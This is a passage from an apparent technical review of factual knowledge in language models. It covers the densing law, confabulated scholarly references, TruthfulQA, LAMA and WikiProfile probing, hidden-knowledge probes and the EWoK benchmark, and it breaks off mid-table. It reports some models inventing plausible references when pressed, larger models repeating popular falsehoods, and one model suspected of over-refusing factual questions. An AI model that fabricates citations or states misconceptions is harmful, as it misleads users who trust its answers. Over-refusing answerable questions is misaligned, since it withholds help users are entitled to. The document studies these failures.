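Li's explanation is that a model learns a fact from text that states it, not from other mentions of the same subject. Thousands of pages name a famous bridge, but very few give the year it opened. The founding years of academic journals were easier to recall than the journals' prominence would suggest. Those of towns were harder, because a town's founding date tends to appear in one section of its Wikipedia article and hardly anywhere else. A small model can therefore write an accurate general description of a town and still get its age wrong.

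Models also tend to answer date questions wrongly, since any plausible year fits the sentence. They gave wrong answers to 37% to 47% of the year questions in some groups, compared with fewer than 1% of questions about capitals.

### The densing law

Small models have improved quickly on many tests, which seems to conflict with a fixed limit on how many facts a parameter can store. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured this improvement as "capability density". They trained a series of small reference models and fitted a curve that predicts test scores from size. For any other model, they used the curve in reverse to find the size of reference model that would get the same score. The model's density is that size divided by its actual size. For example, a 2B model that scores as well as a 6B reference model has a density of 3.

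They calculated the density of 29 open models and found that the highest value available at any time grew as

ln(density) = 0.007 × t + constant

where t is the time in days. Density therefore doubled every ln 2 / 0.007 = 99 days, or about 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM with 2.4B parameters matched or beat the 7B model Mistral, which was only four months older. (The research team also develops the MiniCPM models.) Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law", revealing inherent trends in efficient development*, an announcement of the version published in 2025, gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, based on 51 models.

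Of the five tests in the original study, two covered coding, one mathematics and one logic, and only MMLU mainly tested knowledge. The law might therefore describe better reasoning and coding without any increase in facts per parameter.

Li tested this by adding each model's release date to the calculation. The equation was

score = β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀(size) + β₂ × months

where β₂ is the monthly gain for models of the same size. In this calculation a tenfold increase in size was worth 14.9 points, so a doubling was worth 14.9 × log₁₀ 2, or about 4.5 points. If newer models packed in facts at the rate of the densing law, they would gain those 4.5 points every 3.5 months, which is about 1.3 points a month or 15 a year. Across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the actual gain was 0.13 points a month. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.04 to 0.33, so the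 gain was not statistically different from zero.

With model size held constant, published scores on other tests rose at very different rates. Models gained about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that demand a lot of reasoning. They gained 0.6 points a month on MMLU and only 0.03 on SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions. The SimpleQA figure comes from just ten models, but it agrees with Li's own test. Together, the two results suggest that a new small model can match an old large one on a reasoning exam while knowing far fewer facts.

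This is the most robust result in Li's study. Sturb and LawrenceC tried to overturn it by comparing models only within the same developer or family, leaving out the open-weight reference models, and changing the scoring. The monthly gain stayed within 0.4 points of zero every time. They add that the densing law was never meant to cover recall of rare facts, so Li's result limits the law's scope without refuting it. They also doubt the law itself, partly because developers may have used more and more computing power to train small models.

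In these data, newer open models are not much better at storing rare facts than older ones of the same size. Li concludes that factual knowledge "does not compress", but the data do not support so strong a claim. The upper end of the confidence interval, 0.33 points a month, would still let facts per parameter double about every 14 months. Even if the trend is flat, developers might be able to do better. Junk text greatly reduced useful storage in the capacity experiments, so a model trained on cleaner text could hold many more facts without exceeding 2 bits per parameter.

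### Asking models for scholarly references

Kandpal and colleagues also found that a model's accuracy depends on how many training documents mention the subject of a question. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) combined this factor with model size in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from "energy" to "school dropout prevention in rural areas". A reference is a demanding test of memory because a reader can check its title, authors, year and journal separately.

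SourceVerify, an automated service, compared each reference with real publications. A matching detail raised the score and a contradicted one lowered it, with the most weight on the title and on any identifier. Details that the model left out did not count. For example, the title has a weight of 0.25, the authors 0.20 and the year 0.15, so a reference that gives only these three details and gets the year wrong scores (0.25 + 0.20 − 0.15) / 0.60 = 0.5. Smith and colleagues then multiplied this score by a rating of how relevant the work was to the topic.

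They fitted the formula to 16 models from 1B to 405B that use all their parameters for every token:

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions. If P were the raw parameter count, the formula would give every model a nearly perfect score. S is the number of scholarly works on the topic in the OpenAlex database, a stand-in for how often the topic appears in training text. The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Its curve is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

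For an 8B model and the topic of climate change, which has about 1,200,000 works, the sum in the brackets is 1.34 + 2.80 − 5.19 = −1.05, which gives a quality of 0.26. The table repeats the calculation for other model sizes and for a topic with only 32 works.

| Model size | Climate change | School dropout prevention in rural areas |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 8B | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 405B | 0.81 | 0.35 |

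In this formula, model size matters much more than how common the topic is. Making a model ten times larger raises the sum by 1.48, and the same increase would otherwise take about 1,650 times as many works on the topic. An 8B model would reach a quality of 0.5 only on a topic with about 240 million works, but the broadest topic in the study had fewer than 9 million. The formula predicts that a model would need about 41B parameters to reach 0.5 on climate change and about 1,100B on rural school dropout.

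The formula explains 60% of the variation in the scores. Size alone explains 42%, and the topic adds 18%. To explain why the formula works, Smith and colleagues propose that a model that learns more facts than it has internal dimensions must store them in overlapping directions, so retrieving one fact also brings up traces of others. This interference weakens as the number of dimensions grows, because the typical overlap between two random directions in N dimensions shrinks as 1/√N. Frequent mentions in the training text strengthen a fact's own signal, and the model recalls the fact when that signal exceeds the interference. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their data fit this theory but don't rule out others.

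A separate result supports the idea that larger models can recall less well-known facts. Among the references that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly, most were famous papers, and the median work had 2,419 citations. For the 405B version, the median was 806.

Low scores on rare topics may reflect a shortage of possible right answers as well as weak memory. When only 32 works match a topic, a model asked for ten must recall almost a third of them to answer fully. The study also covers only one kind of fact, in English and with a single prompt, so its coefficients probably do not carry over to capitals or birthdays.

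Matthew Smith, the lead author, co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in its success, so the other four authors checked the service. In 301 ratings, it agreed with them 94.4% of the time and never accepted an invented reference as real. In all 17 disagreements, the service had failed to confirm a real paper whose reference contained some error. Any bias would therefore make models look slightly worse than they are. The team released the checked references for the open models so others can repeat the analysis.

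### Invented references that look real

Models at the bottom of the curve filled in a template instead of recalling papers. Llama 3.2 1B produced 215 references, and the service could verify only 22 of them. Eight of its nine references on political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* (1971), listed with different publication years. Qwen3 8B's 236 references had only 62 different first-author surnames, and an author called Smith appeared in all 24 topics.

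Smith and colleagues suggest that such surnames are common words that fill a slot and don't refer to any particular researcher. The models had learned what a reference looks like, because references in the training text all follow much the same pattern, but they had not learned enough individual papers to fill it in. Zucchet and colleagues saw the same gap during training, when their model named plausible birthplaces long before it could recall any individual's actual birthplace.

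Recall gradually replaced invention as the Llama models grew. Llama 8B produced fully verified references 30% of the time and unverified ones 42% of the time, compared with 63% and 18% for Llama 70B, and 72% and 13% for Llama 405B. The rest were mixtures, such as a real paper with the wrong year or journal. These may be harder to catch than complete inventions, because a quick search for the title finds a real paper.

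The prompt probably increased the number of invented references. It demanded ten and told the models to give only the list, which left little room for an answer such as "I don't know". The models refused only once in the whole study. The experiment shows what small models produce when pressed for an answer, and a prompt that allowed them to decline might have led to fewer inventions.

### Small models above and below the trend

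Some small models recall much more than their size suggests. The formula predicts a quality of 0.15 for an 8B model on a topic in the middle of the study's range, with about 38,000 works. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.32 across the 24 topics, about what the formula predicts for a 38B model. It scored higher than Gemma 3 27B (0.22) and Qwen3 32B (0.29), while Qwen3 8B averaged only 0.05.

Li's test shows similar differences between the same families, although its questions have nothing to do with references. Two 70B Llama models scored like models about four times their size, while several small Qwen models scored like models only 0.3 to 0.4 times theirs. Since two such different tests agree, the gap between the families is probably not a quirk of either method.

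Smith and colleagues attribute these differences to training methods and the choice of training text. This fits the capacity experiments, in which the training text mattered as well as model size. A small model can therefore store unusually many facts for its size, but the total is still small. Even Llama 3.1 8B gave more references that the service could not verify than fully correct ones.

### Why total size matters in mixture-of-experts models

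The capacity experiments suggested that a mixture-of-experts model's total size limits how many facts it can store more than its active size does. For each token, a component called a router selects a few blocks of parameters, called experts, and leaves the others idle. Total size matters because experts that are idle during one question still store facts, and the router can select them for the next. For example, a fact about Oasis could be stored in parameters that the model doesn't use to answer a question about Norway.

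The data broadly support this reasoning. Among 41 mixture-of-experts models in Li's study, total size explained 67% of the variation in factual scores and active size explained 41%. Sturb and LawrenceC point out that part of this gap is a statistical artefact, because most of the models have 10B to 40B active parameters and such a narrow range makes any relationship look weaker. In the first version of the study, predictions of a model's size were typically off by a factor of 1.69 with active parameters and 1.49 with total parameters, a much smaller difference.

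Some models also recall far less than expected from their total size. Llama 4 Scout has 109B parameters and uses 17B for each token, but Li's line, which estimates a model's size from its answers, puts it at only 18B. Li suspects that the model refuses too many questions. Refusals cannot be the whole reason, because Scout did no better when it had to list references. Smith and colleagues scored it at 0.21 on that task, while their formula predicts about 0.48 for a 109B model and 0.22 for a 17B one. GPT-OSS 120B, which uses 5.1B parameters for each token, scored only 0.14.

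Smith and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models generally did worse than ordinary models of the same total size. The capacity experiments showed a smaller loss. The most reasonable guess is that MiniCPM5 knows more than an ordinary 3B model, which is about its active size, and less than an ordinary 15B one.

### When larger models repeated more falsehoods

If models learn what their training text repeats most often, they should learn popular errors along with popular facts. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested this in *TruthfulQA* with 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. They asked these questions of several families of models, including GPT-3 in four sizes, and people judged whether each answer was true.

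When Lin and colleagues tested models of different sizes, the larger ones generally gave fewer true answers. GPT-3 with 350 million parameters gave true answers 37% of the time, and the version with 175 billion did so 20% of the time. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

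The way Lin and colleagues built the test explains only part of the decline. To write 437 of the questions, they tested candidates on the largest GPT-3 and discarded those it reliably got right, which puts that model at a disadvantage. But the largest GPT-3 also did worse than the smallest on the other 380 questions, and so did the largest model in a separate family, GPT-Neo/J. When they changed one to three words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. The larger models had apparently learned more facts and also more of the popular errors.

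Much of the smaller models' apparent honesty came from saying very little, so the result does not mean that they knew more. Lin and colleagues counted an answer as true if it avoided any false statement, so "no comment" and empty replies passed. The share of answers they rated informative rose with size, from 73% to 98% for GPT-3. The share that were both true and informative rose from 14% for the smallest GPT-3 model to 18% for the largest, and from 10% for the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo/J model to 18% for the 6-billion-parameter one.

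Later models reversed the trend. In Lin and colleagues' additional results on a multiple-choice version of the test, the largest Anthropic, InstructGPT and Gopher models improved with size again, although slowly. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT on human preferences, and DeepMind had filtered Gopher's training text more heavily. Anthropic had trained its model to behave as if it were always prompted for helpful and honest answers. Without that training, Anthropic's model still became less truthful as its size increased.

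## Missing facts and facts the model holds but cannot retrieve

A wrong answer lowers a model's score equally whether the model never stored the fact or stored it and could not retrieve it. Accuracy figures for released models therefore don't show how much of small models' shortfall comes from missing knowledge. To separate the two causes, researchers test the same fact in several ways or look for the answer in the model's internal activity.

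### Filling in the blank

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced an influential early probe called LAMA. They started from facts written as triples, such as (Dante, born in, Florence), and wrote one sentence pattern by hand for each relation. The pattern for birthplaces turned this triple into "Dante was born in ___". Each model ranked about 21,000 words as candidates for the gap, and the main score was the share of facts for which it ranked the right word first. The strongest of the six models was BERT-large, with 340 million parameters. BERT learns by filling gaps in text instead of predicting the next word, so the test closely resembled its training.

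Petroni and colleagues argued that the score was a lower bound on what a model knows, because a differently worded prompt might have retrieved the same fact. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) notes, for example, that a model might fail on "Obama is a ___ by profession" but succeed on "Obama worked as a ___". *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) reports that a more varied set of prompts raised BERT's scores significantly.

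But guessing can also raise the score. In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) noticed that BERT gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, which is right, and Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. BERT seemed to be guessing people's languages from their names. They therefore removed two groups of questions from LAMA. Questions in the first group contained the answer, such as who makes the Fiat Multipla, and made up 81% of the questions about manufacturers. Those in the second group were about people whose first name or surname BERT associated with the right language, city or country.

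On the questions that remained, BERT-base, with 110 million parameters, fell from 29.2% to 20.2%, and BERT-large fell from 30.6% to 23.0%. These questions were not much harder than the full set, because BERT-base's score fell by less than a point when Poerner and colleagues replaced the name of each person or thing with an identifying code. So about a quarter to a third of BERT's original score probably depended on helpful names. Since bad wording lowered the score and good guesses raised it, LAMA gave neither a firm upper bound nor a firm lower bound on what BERT knew.

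BERT was trained on Wikipedia, where nearly all these facts appear. *BERT-kNN* (2020) added a Wikipedia search to the model, which raised its LAMA score by about 10 points, and by more on questions where the names don't hint at the answer. So the original model had been trained on many facts that it could not produce, but a successful search doesn't show whether it had stored them.

### Right answers from word counts

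Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, proposed three shortcuts that could produce such answers. A model may repeat a memorised sentence, and then fail when someone rewords it. It may choose the word that most often follows "was born in", whoever the person is. Or it may choose the place that appears most often alongside the person, whatever the question. In their example, Chicago is the place most often mentioned with Barack Obama, so a model using this last shortcut would give it as his birthplace.

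A correlation between word counts and answers would not prove that the counts cause the answers. A place that often appears with a person also tends to appear in sentences that state a true fact about them. The ideal experiment would change the counts and retrain the model, but that costs too much. Elazar and colleagues instead estimated the effect from existing data with

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

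For the last shortcut, X is whether a place is the one that appears most often with the person in the text, Y is whether the model answers with that place, and Z is how often the person and the place appear together. The formula compares cases with similar counts and then averages over all counts, so that an effect of Z is not attributed to X. The study found significant effects of these shortcuts across 32 models. Its results depend on the accuracy of a diagram of what influences what, which the researchers drew up by discussion among themselves.

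Li, Li and colleagues (2022) tested the same suspicion in *How Pre-trained Language Models Capture Factual Knowledge?* by hiding words from the model. In a sentence that gives the dates of Columbus's life but leaves the date of death blank, the words "Columbus" and "died" determine the answer, while the words next to the gap may reveal little about it. They scored the model as one divided by the rank it gave the right answer (1 for first place, 0.5 for second). For BERT-base, hiding the words nearest the gap lowered this score by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.16 for the words that determine the fact and 0.11 for random words. The figures for BERT-large, which is three times the size, were almost identical.

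Neighbouring words had a large effect partly for grammatical reasons, since they show that the gap needs a date. The more revealing result is that the words that determine the fact mattered little more than random ones, although other clues in the sentence, such as the year of birth, could have made up for their loss.

Other critics tested whether answers stay the same when the prompt is reworded. Elazar and colleagues list studies of inconsistency under paraphrase and negation. A model that puts "Florence" after both "Dante was born in" and "Dante was not born in" has linked two names without using the rest of the sentence. The usual measure of paraphrase consistency is the share of prompt pairs that get the same answer. If three of four prompts yield "Florence" and the other yields "Rome", 3 of the 6 pairs agree and consistency is 50%. A model that wrongly answers "Rome" every time scores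 100%, so Li and colleagues multiplied consistency by a measure of accuracy.

### Ten questions about each fact

LAMA tests each fact with one prompt, so it cannot distinguish a fact the model lacks from one the model holds but fails to retrieve with that prompt. Calderon and colleagues built the WikiProfile benchmark to make that distinction. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to pick facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, which most developers probably include in their training data. They also used it to write the questions and, with Google Search, to reject any that had more than one good answer. After manual checks, 2,150 facts remained, each with ten questions.

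The table shows how the ten questions test one fact, that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

| Number and type | What the model receives | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 encoding questions | The Wikipedia text up to the bassist's name, either to continue or with a question at the end | Bobby Paterson |
| 2 direct questions | A question about who the bassist was, in the article's words and in everyday words | Bobby Paterson |
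| 2 reverse questions | A question about which band Paterson formed with the three others, worded in the same two ways | Love and Money |
| 4 multiple-choice questions | Each direct and reverse question with four options | As above |

Thirteen models answered each question eight times with thinking and eight times without. If a model gives c correct and i incorrect answers to a question q, its grade is g(q) = c / (c + i), which leaves out vague answers and refusals. The two main definitions are:

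- A model encodes a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding questions, without thinking.
- A model knows a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for all four direct and reverse questions.

Calderon and colleagues measured encoding only when models answered without thinking, because a model that thinks could work out the answer from other facts. Combining the two definitions gives five profiles. The table shows the percentage of facts in each profile for the four Gemma 3 models and for two of the strongest models in the study.

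| Profile | Gemma 3 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure: neither encoded nor known | 85.2 | 56.7 | 35.3 | 23.1 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Recall failure: encoded, but not known even with thinking | 13.0 | 28.9 | 32.8 | 31.6 | 12.2 | 10.9 |
| Recall with thinking: encoded, and known only with thinking | 0.5 | 3.6 | 7.4 | 8.6 | 21.5 | 14.9 |
| Direct recall: encoded, and known without thinking | 0.9 | 10.4 | 23.6 | 36.2 | 61.6 | 72.2 |
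| Inference: not encoded, but known with thinking | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

### Small models lack facts, large ones fail to reach them

Most of the facts that the smallest models get wrong are missing from the model. Of the facts that Gemma 3 1B did not know even with thinking, 87% were encoding failures. That share falls to 66% at 4B, 52% at 12B and 42% at 27B, and to 13% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encode 95% and 98% of the facts, yet without thinking they fail to recall between a quarter and a third of all facts. Encoding and recall failures are about equally common at around 12B parameters, so the larger models that run on a laptop have both problems.

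Small models store fewer facts than large ones and can recall a smaller share of what they store. Without thinking, the 1B model recalls about 6% of the facts it encodes, the 4B model 24%, the 12B model 37% and the 27B model 47%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that scaling increases what a model stores but does not necessarily improve its access to it. They point out that recall failures grew from 13% of all facts at 1B to 32% at 27B. But a model can only fail to recall facts it has encoded, and the 27B model has encoded five times as many as the 1B model.

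Rare facts follow the same pattern. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the fifth of facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of the fifth from the most-visited pages. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 63.3% in the least-visited group and 84.6% in the most-visited group. Popularity affected recall more than encoding in ten of the 13 models. The three exceptions were Gemma 3 1B, 4B and 12B, so small models often have not encoded a rare fact at all.

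The high figures for the largest models apply to fairly easy facts, each considered important enough for the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article. On Bojie Li's test, which includes minor towns and little-known scientists, even very large models missed most of the hardest questions, and they may lack many of those facts altogether.

### How the definitions widen the gap

A model counts as encoding a fact if it succeeds on at least one of two tries, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it succeeds on all four questions. This difference would produce a gap between facts encoded and facts known even in a model with no recall problem. Suppose a model had a 70% chance of passing each question, independently of the others, and did no better with the Wikipedia text than without it. It would be counted as encoding 1 − 0.3² = 91% of facts and knowing only 0.7⁴ = 24% of them.

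This effect explains less of the actual gaps, because a model that answers one question about a fact correctly is more likely to answer the others correctly too. With thinking off, GPT-5 recalled about 65% of its encoded facts when all four questions counted, and 83% when only the two direct questions did. About half of its apparent recall problem therefore comes from requiring the reverse questions. The rest is a real shortfall, because GPT-5 could state those facts when given the Wikipedia text but not reliably without it.

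The strict rule also makes small models look worse than they would to someone asking one question at a time. By this definition, 0.9% of the facts count as known to Gemma 3 1B, but it will answer a larger share of direct questions correctly, because for many facts it will get one or two of the four questions right.

The test for encoding also has a weakness, because its two questions supply about 100 words of an article, which may be enough to guess some answers. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude such answers when they chose the facts. Any that remained would affect the smallest models most, because they encode so few facts that a few lucky guesses would noticeably raise the total. The choice of threshold makes less difference. When it was raised from 0.5 to 0.99, the largest models still encoded nearly all the facts and still failed to recall many of them.

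They found that rewording had no significant effect, but they compared overall success under two wordings, and a model can have the same success rate under both while succeeding on different facts. If a model recalls the bassist under only one wording and the site of a film premiere under only the other, the totals match, but neither fact is robust to paraphrase. Earlier experiments with invented facts suggest that this sensitivity to wording is more likely for facts a model has been trained on in a single wording.

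### The reversal curse

A model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer a question that gives B and asks for A, a weakness that Berglund and colleagues documented and named the reversal curse. Calderon and colleagues examine it in WikiProfile, where all but one of the 13 models recalled fewer facts when asked in reverse. With thinking turned off, GPT-5 recalled 83% of its encoded facts when asked in the direct order and 74% when asked in reverse. The effect is less clear in small models because most of their errors are on facts they miss in both directions.

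When the models had four options to choose from, reverse questions were no longer harder than direct ones. They were easier for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models hold the link in both directions but fail to retrieve it in one.

A simpler explanation needs only a one-way link. Training teaches a model to predict later words from earlier ones, so an article that begins with Love and Money and then mentions Bobby Paterson strengthens the link from the band to the bassist. A reverse question without options gives the model "Bobby Paterson" and requires the reverse link, which may hardly exist. When the options include "Love and Money", the model can start from the band's name, follow the trained link to Paterson and match him to the question. In the capacity experiments, models needed as much room for reversed facts as for unrelated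 ones, which also suggests that they store each direction separately.

In either case, the model holds something that a plain question does not retrieve. But the multiple-choice result is weaker evidence for a two-way link than it appears, because a model can also reach the right option by ruling out the others.

### Reading the answer from internal activity

Some probes bypass the model's answers altogether. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers, called a hidden state. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes this list, h, and calculates

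score = σ(w · h + b)

The probe multiplies each number in h by its weight in the list w, adds the products and a constant b, and applies the sigmoid function σ to the total. Researchers fit the weights to examples with known labels, such as right and wrong answers, and leave the language model unchanged. If the probe then labels answers to new questions correctly, the hidden states must contain information that separates right answers from wrong ones.

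The probe may learn the answers itself. Given enough examples, it might learn that "BMW" is usually the right manufacturer and score well without using anything the model holds about a particular vehicle. A control task detects this. Researchers toss a coin once for each company name, use the result as the label wherever that name appears, and train a second probe on these labels. The language model has no information about the coin tosses, so the second probe can score well only by memorising names. If the real probe reaches 90%, that is weak evidence about the model when the control probe reaches 85%, but much stronger evidence when the control probe stays near 50%.

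Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used a linear probe to look for hidden knowledge, meaning facts that show in a model's internal activity but not in its answers. They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. Each model produced 1,000 answers to every question, and the researchers added the right answer from their dataset if the model had not produced it. They paired right answers with wrong ones and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher.

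Gemma was asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name "B58" with a BMW engine. Of the six different answers, two were right ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong, which gives eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. By Gemma's probability of writing each answer, the right one ranked higher in only 3 pairs, because "BMW" came first and "Volvo Buses" came last. When Gemma judged whether each proposed answer was correct, the right one ranked higher in 5. The probe, which reads Gemma's hidden states, ranked the right one higher in all 8.

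For all three models and all four kinds of question, the probe ranked answers better than any method based on the model's output. Its average advantage was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

Gekhman and colleagues took several steps to stop the probe from learning the facts itself. They removed test questions from its training set, and for marriages they made sure that no person named in a training question was the answer to a test question. The wrong answers in training came from the model itself, so the probe could not succeed just by spotting implausible ones. They also trained the probe mainly on questions the model could answer. Otherwise the probe might have learned to detect whether the model held facts about a subject, which would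 not help it choose between two answers to the same question.

Unlike a control task, these steps do not account for the same manufacturer or record label being the right answer in both training and test questions. But the advantage also appeared for spouses, where knowing one couple doesn't help identify the next, so repeated answers cannot explain all of it. The probe could also have learned to favour names written in a standard form, because the correct training examples matched the dataset's spelling exactly, while the wrong ones were the model's more random attempts. That preference would help the answers that the researchers added by hand.

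Even if the advantage is real, it has limited practical benefit. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. If the right answer had always been among the candidates, the same probe would have reached 32.0%. The three models are almost the same size, because the method needs so much computing, and the differences between them show that size is not the only influence on how much a model hides. The study therefore establishes hidden knowledge in models of 7B to 9B parameters, but not whether a 1B model hides more or less of what it stores.

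Calderon and colleagues suggest that such knowledge may be tied to a context rather than hidden, and that the right prompt could bring it out. A direct test would be to give the three models the opening of the relevant article and check whether they produce the answers they failed to give in 1,000 plain attempts.

### What thinking recovers

Thinking helps models recall some of these facts, even though a question such as who played bass in a band requires no reasoning. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking, in models trained to do it, recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and at most 20% of those not encoded. It helped most where recall was weakest. For example, GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones.

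In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) identified two reasons why thinking helps models recall facts. One is that it gives the model extra computation, which helps regardless of the thinking's content. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on a set of hard factual questions rose to 26.2%, from 20.6% without thinking. Writing the sentence once helped less, and accuracy fell again when the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

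The other reason thinking helps is that recalling related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when thinking was off. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and answered correctly. It also answered correctly with thinking off when the researchers gave it the facts from its own list, leaving out the statement that identified the tenth king. Filler of the same length did not help. Such lists generally recovered most of the benefit of thinking.

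A false fact in the list can make the final answer less likely to be right. On the hard questions, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when every fact that Gekhman and colleagues could check in the thinking was true, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. Part of this gap arises because harder questions produce more errors in both the thinking and the final answer. A smaller gap remained when they compared different attempts at the same question.

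Small models seem to gain much less from thinking. In the Gemma 3 results, thinking recovered about 4% of the encoded but not directly known facts at 1B, 11% at 4B, 18% at 12B and 21% at 27B. It also made the 4B, 12B and 27B models less consistent. They were more likely to get at least one of eight answers right but less likely to get nearly all of them right, which is a poor trade-off for someone who asks only once.

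Size may not be the main reason, because Gemma 3 was not trained to think and did so only when prompted. The smallest model in *Thinking to Recall*, Qwen3 32B, was trained to think, and thinking raised its score by a larger percentage than it raised the scores of the two stronger Gemini models. A small model with the same training might recover more than Gemma did. But it would still have fewer true facts to build on, and a 1B model never stored the large majority of facts, which thinking can do little to recover.

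## Fluent grammar without everyday knowledge

Almost everyone knows that if they face a piano and turn left, the piano will be on their right. Writers rarely state this kind of everyday knowledge because readers already have it, so it appears in a model's training text much less often than correct grammar, which is in nearly every sentence. When researchers measure both in the same model, the smallest models score far higher on grammar than on everyday knowledge.

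### Command of language and knowledge of the world

Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, distinguish formal from functional competence. Formal competence is command of a language's rules and patterns. It includes writing "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" instead of "is asleep", even though the singular "bedroom" comes just before the verb. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also requires reasoning, world knowledge and an understanding of other people. Mahowald and colleagues argue that people easily confuse the two because, until recently, every fluent speaker they met was also a thinking person.

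The distinction rests on evidence from the human brain. A stroke or degenerative disease can cause global aphasia, which leaves a person able to use and understand hardly any words. Some people with it can still play chess, do arithmetic, reason about cause and effect, and handle complex social situations. In brain scans of healthy people, a network of areas, usually on the left side, responds when they hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do sums, solve logic problems or think about what someone else believes.

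This evidence shows that language and thought can separate in people, but not that they do so in software. People with global aphasia also keep their knowledge and lose their language, which is the opposite of what critics say about small models. Showing that models can be fluent without knowing much requires testing models. Mahowald and colleagues conclude from such tests that models' formal competence in English is near human level, while their functional competence is patchy and improves less consistently as models grow.

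### How to score a pair of sentences

A model passes a minimal pair on grammar if it finds the grammatical sentence more probable. A sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which researchers usually add up as logarithms:

log P(sentence) = Σ log P(token | all earlier tokens)

The two sentences about dogs are identical up to the verb, so only the probabilities from the verb onward affect the comparison. Suppose a model gives "are" a probability of 30% and "is" 10%, then gives "asleep" 2% after "are" and 3% after "is". The two endings have probabilities of 0.6% and 0.3%, so the model passes. It would also pass with 0.31% and 0.30%, because the test only checks which ending is more probable.

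BLiMP, the standard test of this kind, has 67 sets of pairs. According to *What Should Baby Models Read* (2024), they cover 12 areas of English grammar. Random guessing would score 50%.

Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences tests knowledge less reliably than it tests grammar. A model that gives "The fox chased the rabbit" a higher probability than "The rabbit chased the fox" may have learned something about foxes, or the first sentence may have appeared more often in its training data.

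### Crossing two situations with two statements

*Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that removes this shortcut. Each EWoK item has two contexts and two target sentences, and each target fits only one of the contexts. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns left in one context and right in the other. The two targets place the piano to Ali's right and to Ali's left. The table shows invented probabilities, in millionths, for a model that would get this item half right.

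| Target | After "Ali turns left" | After "Ali turns right" |
|---|---|---|
| "The piano is right of Ali." | 4 | 3 |
| "The piano is left of Ali." | 2 | 1 |

Ivanova and colleagues compare the numbers within each row. The first target is correctly more probable after the left turn (4) than after the right turn (3). The second target should be more probable after the right turn, but it is less probable (1 against 2). Each correct row earns half a point.

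This model gives the first target a higher probability in both contexts, but that doesn't raise its score, because each comparison keeps the target fixed. Favoring one context doesn't help either. If log P(target | context) were the sum of a number for the target and a number for the context, the context with the higher number would win both rows, and one of those wins would be wrong. To score above 50% over many items, a model has to assign probabilities that depend on how context and target fit together.

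The full test has 4,374 items in 11 domains. Ivanova and colleagues wrote 880 templates and filled each one five times with different names, objects and places. Their software can also replace objects with made-up words such as "florp", much as other researchers replace the variables in causal questions.

### Better with people than with space

Ivanova and colleagues tested 20 open-weight models of 1.3B to 70B parameters. They also asked 1,262 people to rate how much sense the combinations made, and these ratings matched the intended answers 95% of the time. The best model, a 40B version of Falcon, reached 80%. The table gives accuracy by domain, in percent, with an example of a link each one tests.

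| Domain | Example | Average model | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interactions | Being rude to someone is insulting them | 86 | 95 | 100 |
| Social properties | A dependable person is trustworthy | 84 | 91 | 100 |
| Material dynamics | Fabric folds and liquid pours | 82 | 89 | 91 |
| Social relations | The one who pays the salary is the boss | 76 | 86 | 99 |
| Quantitative properties | Someone who needs more doesn't have enough | 73 | 82 | 99 |
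| Physical dynamics | A rolling object rotates and a sliding one doesn't | 71 | 92 | 83 |
| Agent properties | Liking one thing less means preferring the other | 68 | 78 | 98 |
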